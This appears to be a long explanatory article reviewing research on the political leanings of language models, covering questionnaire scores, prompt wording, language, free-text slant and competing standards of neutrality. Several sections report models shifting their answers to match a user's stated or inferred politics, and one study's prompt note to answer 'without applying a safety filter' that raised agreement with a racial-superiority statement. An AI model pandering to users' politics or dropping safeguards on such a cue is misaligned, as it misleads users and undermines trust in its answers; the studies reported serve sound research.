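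Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions, with conservative answers scored +1 and liberal answers −1. Ana gives five of each, so her mean is 0. Every answer is 1 away from that mean, and her variance is 1. Ben gives nine liberal answers and one conservative one, so his mean is −0.8. Nine of his answers are 0.2 from the mean and one is 1.8 from it, which gives a variance of (9 × 0.04 + 3.24) ÷ 10, or 0.36. Ana's mean is in the centre, but she may still hold extreme views, such as wanting to ban abortion completely and have the government run every hospital.

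The models had an average variance of 0.60, almost the same as the strong partisans' average of 0.61 and below the 0.79 of the median voter in the survey. The study's introduction nevertheless likens most models to the median voter in this respect.

However, the variance depends only on how many liberal answers a model gave, regardless of which questions they were on. Since +1 and −1 both have a square of 1, the variance always equals 1 minus the square of the mean. A variance of 0.60 means that about 18 per cent of the answers, or roughly 8 out of 46, go against the respondent's usual side. For the median voter, the figure is about 27 per cent, or 12 answers. Saying that models are as consistent as strong partisans therefore only means that their answers are about as one-sided. It doesn't show constraint in Converse's sense, where one view predicts another. Answers of "support" or "oppose"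 also don't show how strong a view is, so Ana could equally be a lukewarm centrist.

Positions on separate issues are more informative. The table uses figures from Aldahoul and colleagues. On each issue, 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 is that of the average strong Republican, so a negative number is a position to the left of the average strong Democrat.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 | Mistral Large |
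|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.84 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

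With all eight issues weighted equally, Claude 4.6 Sonnet averages 0.34, close to the median voter's 0.30. But it is to the right of the average strong Republican on guns and to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare and spending. GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue.

These offsets lean liberal across the group as a whole. About half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was clearest on healthcare, spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between those two averages. Each issue score in the table is based on only four to eight questions, so changing a single answer can shift a model's score substantially.

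### Grok, Mistral and other exceptions

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, departs most often from the pattern, mainly on economics. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, Grok 4 was almost at the economic centre of the Political Compass (−0.4) and was the only one of the 26 models right of centre on the SapplyValues economic scale. In a follow-up with seven models, a later version, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 3.0 on the Political Compass economic scale, clearly on the right. Both versions were strongly libertarian on social questions. In the role-played situations of *PoliticsBench*, seven of the eight models leaned left, while Grok's average was slightly to the right, but its scores varied too much to distinguish that average from zero.

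On the American survey, Grok 4 was far to the right on guns, but it scored the same as GPT-4o on healthcare and government spending. Its right-wing economic results on the Political Compass may therefore depend on the kind of question. The Political Compass covers general principles, such as whether freer markets make freer people, while the survey covers particular American policies.

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a conservative one on policing. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, was further right on policing, with a score of 1.11, and as liberal as the others on healthcare. It seems that a generally left-leaning model can easily give right-wing answers on law and order.

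A model can also score near the centre because its answers depend little on the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the answer options, so a model that keeps picking the same position in the list scores near zero. The larger models in that test mostly leaned libertarian-left. A score near zero from one of the smaller models was more likely to reflect a weak signal than moderate politics.

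### Economic, social or both

Models' questionnaire answers lean left on both economic and social issues. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all leaned left on the Political Compass and on a 25-item Pew Research Center quiz when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. Average Political Compass scores, on a scale from −2 to 2, ranged from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick.

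*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) let ten models answer "neutral" or refuse on every question across 20 topics, which addresses the objection that quizzes without a neutral option push models into taking sides. Most of the models still came out as progressive and collectivist. They firmly and consistently supported women's rights, LGBTQ+ inclusion and environmental protection. They were mostly neutral on religion and individualism, and gave strong answers on both sides on free speech and competition. The cultural leaning therefore looks firmer than the economic one when models are free to abstain, although the collectivism scale also covers matters other than economics.

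The country also affects how far left the economic answers are. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with European parties on motions that parliaments had voted on. In the Netherlands, the models' economic scores were roughly 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), similar to those of social-liberal and centre-left parties. An answer on public healthcare that puts a model to the left of American Democrats may be unremarkable in the Netherlands. In Spain, models agreed most with the left-wing parties, very little with the conservative People's Party and even less with the far-right Vox.

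The strongest evidence against a general leaning comes from Switzerland. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in before elections. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. The eight that answered had, on average, agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referendums. How far left a model was on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

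Two of the models hardly seemed to respond to the politics of the proposals. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Grok would therefore have looked conservative if the test had included only the progressive proposals.

The referendum results also have weaknesses. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two, which makes the sizes of the differences hard to compare. The prompts also included the date of each vote, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of 48. It may have memorized some results from its training text, in which case its votes would reflect what the Swiss majority wanted and reveal little about its own leaning. Even so, the change in direction is large enough that a left-wing score on a questionnaire is poor evidence of how a model would vote on an actual law.

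## How wording and the apparent questioner change the answers

A questionnaire score describes a model's lasting leaning only if it stays about the same when the questions are asked differently. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that scores on the Political Compass Test fail this condition, and much of the later criticism builds on their experiments.

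### Forced choice

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models. Ten used forced choice, in which the prompt told the model to pick one of the four answers, so it couldn't stay neutral or explain that both sides had a point. Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and gave the 62 statements to ten models of the time, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Four models never picked an option, and the highest rate was 76 per cent of the statements, from a small Mistral model. In a sample of 100 answers that picked nothing, nearly all stated that the model could not express an opinion, 63 set out arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals.

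Forced choice therefore turns many balanced answers into partisan ones. The picks can still suggest a leaning, since a model without one should pick left and right about equally often, but they can't show how strong the leaning is. Kour and colleagues allowed neutral answers and refusals and still found mostly progressive models, so forced choice doesn't fully explain the progressive leaning.

How the prompt tried to force a choice also mattered. Some prompts added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose, and one added that the user's grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any version. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped choosing when the prompt included a threat.

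Tiny changes in wording moved the scores a long way. When the prompt asked for the Mistral model's "perspective" on each statement, it scored −3.6 on economics and −5.2 on social questions. When asked how it "perceives" the statement, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz makers' own chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Although the exact scores were unreliable, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings.

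Röttger and colleagues also had the two models argue a clear position in free text, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed, and none changed from disagreement to agreement. This looks more like a tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other than a change of politics. But a tendency to agree can't explain the left-wing scores, because it would push a model to the right. By the count in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of the 62 statements and the left-wing answer to only 20.

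### Three hundred ways of asking

Those experiments used models from 2023 and changed one thing at a time. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, tests eight newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families and changes several parts of the prompt at once. It varies the language, the instruction, any note about the purpose of the test, the order of the options and whether they are labelled with letters or numbers. Trying every combination would take tens of thousands of versions of the quiz for each model, so the researchers drew 300 combinations with Latin hypercube sampling. This method spreads a limited sample evenly, so each of the 14 languages appears about 21 times.

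They also recorded the probability of each of the four options instead of a single pick, so a near tie doesn't look like a firm opinion. If the answer options weren't shuffled, as described earlier, a model that always picks the first option would score more than 4 points from the centre on the social axis, regardless of the statements' content.

Language, the wording of the instruction and the format of the answers moved the scores most. Changing the language typically shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to 10. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a default economic score of −2.73, so a typical language effect would be roughly a fifth to a third of its distance from the centre. Compressing the models to save memory made little difference.

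The larger models still clearly leaned libertarian-left after this averaging. In the largest Gemma model, 71 per cent of economic answers and 70 per cent of social answers were in the libertarian-left direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figures for the largest Qwen model were 67 and 69 per cent. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly at chance.

One note in the prompt, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect than the rest. When models wrote out an answer before choosing, this note moved social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction for all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Average agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. These models therefore score low on authoritarianism partly because they are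 free to reject a statement's premise.

### The language of the question

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that changing the language usually shifted a model's scores but preserved their relative positions. A model playing a left-libertarian still scored closer to the left-libertarian corner than to the opposite one in Slovenian or Persian. The researchers attributed the shifts to translation and to the models' uneven grasp of different languages, and saw no sign that the models had a separate political outlook in each language.

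In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu report a larger effect of language. They asked two American and two Chinese models 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 300 times each. The answers clustered by language more than by model. An American and a Chinese model answering in English resembled each other more than either resembled itself answering in Chinese.

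The two findings are compatible because a model's English and Chinese answers overlapped almost completely on most questions and differed widely on a minority. An overall score dilutes those large gaps, which are visible when the questions are compared one by one. The World Values Survey also covers well-being and social trust, so some of the differences may be unrelated to left and right.

Han and Liu then added short persuasive passages to some questions. Conservative passages moved the answers most in English, and liberal passages moved them most in simplified Chinese. A result about how easily a model's answers move to the right may therefore hold only for English.

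### Political cues in the prompt

A user's choice of words can reveal a political side. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 per cent for three closed commercial models. Across all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, with each answer leaning toward the side associated with the term used.

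Loaded assumptions had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For example, one question mentioned pressure on public services and its counterpart mentioned economic growth. This effect is harder to interpret, because a model's answer can include the premise that immigration puts pressure on hospitals without taking a different position on immigration policy.

Researchers disagree about which axis is easier to move. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling the model in a system prompt to take a left-wing or right-wing position changed few answers in most models. Putting four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message moved the economic answers a good deal and the personal ones much less. When the researchers reversed the test questions so that "no" became the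 answer in favour of freedom, most models shifted even more, but in the wrong direction. Some of the original economic shift may therefore have been a learned pattern of saying yes or no. In a later test that mixed both versions of the questions, most models moved mainly on personal freedom. Only the two small GPT-5 models moved as expected on both axes throughout.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found much larger shifts when they told models to play a character. They added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to 200,000 short character descriptions and had models take the Political Compass test as each character. In the three largest models, the right-authoritarian label moved the average score by 4.7 to 5.6 points on economics and by about 7 points, a third of the whole scale, on social questions. The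 left-libertarian label moved it by only 0.9 to 1.8 points on economics and 1.9 to 2.4 on social questions. These models can easily give right-wing answers.

### When a conservative asks

Bernardelle's study applied the label to the character the model was playing, whereas *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, applied it to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that political questionnaires partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

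In April 2026, researchers gave six models the Political Compass, the 25-item Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a long-running opinion survey. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most, changing only a sentence at the start. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another presented the questioner as a progressive Democrat. In the rest, the questioner was an academic studying language models or a researcher from a progressive or a conservative think tank. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

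For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement along the list of options that would turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and a model answers "strongly support". Among Democrats, 60 per cent choose that option, 30 per cent the next and 10 per cent the one after. To match the model, 30 per cent of Democrats would have to move one step and 10 per cent two steps, an average of 0.5 steps. Dividing by three steps, the longest possible move, gives a distance of 0.17. If Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent across the four options, their distance is (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2) ÷ 3, or 0.67. The model's answer therefore counts as closer to the Democrats.

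The table shows the share of the 500 questions on which each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats. The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, in which the models first had to name the answer the asker "wants to hear".

| Opening sentence | Closer to Democrats, range across six models | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer, average |
|---|---|---|
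| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and put all six closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also moved right of centre on the Political Compass. GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. The academic's introduction changed the share by no more than 5 points in any model.

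Measured by distance, the models moved an average of 0.081 towards Republicans and 0.010 towards Democrats, an eightfold difference. All six models showed this asymmetry, so its direction is reliable. The eightfold figure is not reliable, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. When the researchers averaged four answers to each question instead of using one, the models on average came no closer to Democrats. The imbalance is smaller when counted in questions, because the progressive sentence raised the share by 10 to 17 points.

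### Agreement, a ceiling or a role

Törnberg and Schimmel infer that an ordinary questionnaire already implies an asker who wants left-wing answers. They read part of the left-wing score as agreement with this imagined person, which would explain why a progressive introduction adds little while a conservative one changes the answers a great deal. Their most direct evidence is the 75 per cent figure in the table. The models also named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time when asked to describe the person behind the question.

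The asymmetry alone doesn't support this reading, because any model that starts on the left has less room to move left. In the example above, a model that answers "strongly support" by default can't move any closer to the Democrats when a progressive asks, but it can move a long way towards the Republicans. The role-playing models in Bernardelle's study showed a similar imbalance, even though they had no partisan user to agree with.

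The researchers accept that a ceiling fits their data. They add that the models furthest to the left by default also shifted the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, and take this as a sign that the models accommodate the asker. But if every model ends up giving roughly the typical Republican answer, the one that starts furthest from it must shift the most, whatever the cause. The correlation is also based on only six models.

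Other results from the same study count against the idea that the default leaning is mostly flattery. When the models rated the likely asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the middle. The researchers also tried introductions from an ordinary American, a student with civics homework and a retiree with a mailed survey. On the 30 most divisive questions, these changed the average distance from Democrats by −0.01 to 0.04, while the conservative Republican's introduction changed it by 0.47. If the models lean left to please an academic, the retiree's introduction should have made more difference. A model's claim that the asker wants the Democratic answer may just reflect the answer it would give anyway.

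A simpler explanation for the conservative result is role-taking. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is close to an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, and a model may treat it as one. Role-taking probably contributes, but it can't explain everything. The answers also moved to the right, though by less, when the questioner introduced themselves as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that introduction doesn't suggest that the model should play a role.

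Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, more directly separated playing a political role from adapting to the user's politics. They asked models for short commentaries on news items, and a panel of three models, two of which were also being tested, scored the political slant. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included an opinion from the user, and some gave the model a political role. The assigned role changed a model's starting slant but had little effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted it. Playing a conservative and adapting to a conservative user therefore seem to be at least partly separate processes.

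Among the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested without a role, some responded more to the user's identity and others more to a stated opinion. Combining the two usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A model whose answers change little in response to a user's arguments may still answer differently when given the user's identity.

The best reading of the evidence is that models do give left-leaning answers to an unidentified or politically neutral asker, and that many of them abandon those answers when the asker says they are conservative. It is unknown how much of the default leaning is agreement with an imagined asker, because every prompt implies some kind of asker.

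### Real users with real histories

Few people state their party before asking a question, so a more realistic test is whether a chat assistant adapts its answers to what it has stored about the user. Researchers at Princeton tested this in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five American states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the November midterms. A browser extension asked each person's own account the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not told which answers used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans).

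The researchers asked each question twice in each setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant more than two answers without memory did, but only by 0.12 of a standard deviation, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 of a standard deviation towards the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both times with memory on. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it. The researchers describe their figures as preliminary.

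The effect is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, probably mainly because the cue is weaker. A stated identity gives the user's politics in the same message as the question, while a stored history may contain only details such as a job, a town and some recipes, from which the model would have to guess. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a user's stated ideology changed answers far more than race, gender, age or education did, even though all of these are related to politics in real populations.

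The tasks also differed. The Princeton questions were about where candidates stand or what tariffs have done, and the answers were several sentences long, so any slant came mostly from emphasis. Törnberg and Schimmel asked for the model's own view as a single letter, so a small change in probability can change the answer. The Princeton comparison may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

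Indirect cues can still strongly affect a model's answers when they are recent and plentiful. A ten-minute argument about immigration provides many more of them than a single question about a Senate race. In *AI Pandering* (2026), other language models played users with various political outlooks in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, but never stated an ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of the conversations, most strongly when the user's views were extreme.

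### What a single score can mean

When a prompt contains no political cue, a large model's left-of-centre score is fair evidence of which side its answers will fall on. This result is consistent across paraphrases, languages, option orders and several neutral askers, so the premise that models have a stable leaning holds in this limited sense.

If swapping in a synonym can move a model's score by more than 2 points, a 1-point gap between two companies' models means little unless both were tested with many wordings. Repeating a quiz in new conversations, as Sakhawat and colleagues did, captures the variation between runs but not between wordings. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help either. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that this makes repeated answers look steadier but makes them more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

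A model's default score doesn't predict the answers it will give to someone who says they are conservative, so researchers need a separate score for each kind of questioner. Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local" claims about a model's opinions, tied to a particular use and way of asking, rather than "global" ones.

The same caution applies to any comparison between a model's positions and its values. If one prompt seems to come from a pollster asking about taxes and another from a churchgoer asking about obedience, a model could express left-wing positions and traditional values simply by adapting to each questioner. A fair test has to ask both sets of questions in the same way and make them appear to come from the same person.

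## Political slant in free text and the problem of a neutral standard

People ask chat assistants to draft a letter about a planned wind farm, explain a tariff or help with an essay on the death penalty, but few give them a 62-item quiz. Such a text can be slanted in the position it takes, the arguments it includes, the space it gives each one and the words it uses. To measure slant, researchers have to label each answer, for example as left, right or balanced, so they must decide what counts as balanced. That decision can affect the result more than the choice of model does.

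### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to several chatbots. It sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both, and counted "both" as balanced. Wulfsohn (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, that ChatGPT had a left-leaning bias 80 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in the other 57 per cent. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

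The *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The word limit left about 15 words per side for an answer that covered both. A critic of the test reran it on two models, removing these instructions in stages. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
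|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so it makes little sense to count a "no" as left-wing. But the filter also imposes a standard, because it excludes positions that too few voters hold, even if people in government are arguing for them.

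The critic also concedes that the slant is real. Two AI judges scored the answers again, this time for any preference between the sides. On the questions that remained after filtering, with no special instructions, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments, but only 21.1 per cent failed to treat the right-leaning arguments seriously. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5 per cent of answers showed a leftward preference, and all of those still treated the right-leaning arguments seriously. The judges also rated the overall leaning of each answer and placed 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, most of them only moderately.

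Of the same GPT-5.5 answers, 15.8 per cent therefore count as slanted if a researcher looks for missing arguments, and 72.6 per cent if the researcher looks for preferences. Neither figure is an error, because an answer can set out both sides of the death penalty debate fairly and then recommend abolition. The *Post*'s method can't detect that preference, so a model that always mentioned both sides and always chose the left-wing policy would pass as neutral.

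### One answer, six standards

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should cut its carbon emissions. A model replies that human activity is warming the planet and that cutting emissions is worth the cost. The first claim is a scientific finding, while the second is a judgment about costs and benefits. The table applies six standards of neutrality to this reply.

| Standard | What counts as neutral | Verdict on the reply |
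|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | Arguments from both sides | Slanted, because it gives no argument against |
| Median voter | The view in the middle of the electorate | Probably close to neutral in the United States |
| Readers' judgement | Readers of both parties see no slant | Unknown until someone asks them; Republicans may see slant |
| Party speech | Wording no closer to one party's speeches than to the other's | Depends on the vocabulary, whatever the conclusion |
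| Equal treatment | Requests from left and right get equally good help | Impossible to say without the reply to a matching request |
| Evidence | Claims go no further than the evidence | First half neutral; second half depends on values too |

Rewriting the reply to meet one standard can make it fail another. For example, adding a paragraph of doubts about whether humans cause global warming would make its coverage more even but also make it less accurate.

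In the issue scores given earlier, the median American voter's position on climate is close to the average strong Democrat's. Grok 4 is nearer to that voter than Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which is to the voter's right. The median-voter standard also changes with the electorate, as the Dutch results showed. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because, they argue, bias means a departure from neutrality and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality.

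### Stance in essays and articles

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the largest free-text test. Its lead author, Paul Röttger, also led the criticism of the Political Compass Test described above. The researchers extracted 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations between users and chatbots. They worded each issue in a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one, which makes about 2.49 million possible prompts. In November 2024 they ran a sample of 636,000 prompts on eight models, with five answers to each, and had another model label every answer on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal.

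They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its answers to the neutral version got the same label. Every model had a default stance on more than 70 per cent of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180, of which 69 were neutral and almost all the rest were for or against.

Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. GPT-4o-mini nearly always wrote neutral text about the ethics of abortion. But it consistently wrote positively about reducing carbon emissions and about gender-inclusive language, two subjects that divide Americans much as abortion does. Neutrality therefore seems to depend on whether a model treats a subject as controversial.

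To measure partisan slant, Röttger and colleagues needed an outside comparison, so they matched 20 of the issues to votes by self-described Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. They placed models and voters on a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, and their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On some issues, the models went further than either party. For example, they scored about −0.5 on the death penalty, while Democrats split almost evenly (−0.04).

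These figures need some care because the website's voters are volunteers and the 20 issues may not represent American politics. The two scales also differ, since a voter has to choose yes or no, while a model's score reflects what share of its essays argue for each side. The direction of the slant is still hard to dismiss, because all eight models shared it and each issue appeared in a thousand different tasks.

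Users can override a model's default stance, but more easily on some issues than on others. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly positive text on 167 issues when asked to be positive, and mainly negative text on 197 when asked to be negative. The more positive its essays on an issue were when no stance was requested, the harder it was to get wholly negative ones. It also often added an unrequested point for the other side.

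### The Swedish election texts

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 of the writing templates, translated into Swedish, and the same three framings. Six models wrote 148,302 texts. Most of the proposals came from online voter guides, which also record where each of the eight parliamentary parties stands, from −2 (completely disagree) to 2 (completely agree). The researchers placed the models on the same scale and measured each model's distance from each party.

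The Social Democrats were the closest party for all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

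The data give only weak support for that reading. Every party's position on every issue is between 1 and 2 points from zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would score 0 throughout, which would put it between 1 and 2 points from every party. All 48 published distances are in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92, so they don't show whether a model has centrist views or no consistent views.

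The wording of the prompts is a second problem. In *IssueBench* a neutral prompt named a subject, such as capitalism. The Swedish study's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already requests one side. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok scored 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that only the socially conservative parties strongly support. They scored 0.63 in favour of imprisoning children. The models seem to have argued for whatever the prompt proposed, which would make a model's average look moderate.

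Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals may explain why opposing majorities were absent. They had also not finished checking the automatic labels against human ones. The differences between models are more reliable than the distances to parties, because every model received the same prompts. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in support of 50. Since all the models faced the same pressure to agree, Grok's opposition to a third legal gender (−0.46) is good evidence of a more conservative stance on that issue.

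### What readers and AI judges see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public judge neutrality. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers for slant, which produced 180,126 judgements. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven.

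The study's most important result is that Republicans and Democrats agreed the models were slanted. If only Republicans had seen a slant, their perception might have reflected just their political distance from the models. Democrats probably liked the answers, so they had less reason to complain about them.

Readers also saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of Musk's xAI. Other tests would not predict this order, since xAI's Grok has usually been among the models furthest to the right on questionnaires. The tests used different versions of the models, but readers may also react to tone and emphasis that multiple-choice answers leave out.

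When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". This is useful to a company that wants users from both parties, but a reply that called the human role in global warming "complex" might please more readers while being less accurate. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that plainly stated facts may strike readers as biased. He added that a neutral stance can favour the status quo. If every answer about a proposed reform ends by noting good points on both sides, the existing law stays in place by default.

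Surveys on this scale are expensive, so most researchers use other language models as judges. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real users' political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sent the users' questions to five newer models. Three judge models then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which model had written it. All three gave usable verdicts on 883 conversations. The judges rated most answers neutral, from 64 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 81 per cent for the original GPT answers. The table shows how they classified the rest.

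| Model | Liberal | Conservative | Net liberal lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 12.8% | 6.5% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 13.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 4.1% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 2.8% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 2.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 6.0% | 23.5 |

All six leaned liberal overall on questions that users had chosen. Grok and the original GPT models have nearly the same net figure, but Grok was neutral much less often and gave more liberal and more conservative answers. Most of its answers about alternate histories in which the Nazis won or survived were labeled conservative. These make up roughly a third of all its answers given that label, and a reader might reasonably refuse to call them conservative.

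The judges' verdicts are also open to doubt. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the judges came from Anthropic and Mistral, whose models they were judging. Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict accurately how users would perceive an answer. A judge model's standard of neutrality comes from its own training, and if that standard is politically slanted, its scores will be too.

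A slant that judges can detect may still have little effect on readers. In the same paper, 1,523 Americans discussed policies with a model for three minutes at a time. Models instructed to argue one side shifted people's stances towards it, but models behaving as usual had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked these models for their strong leanings on the topic.

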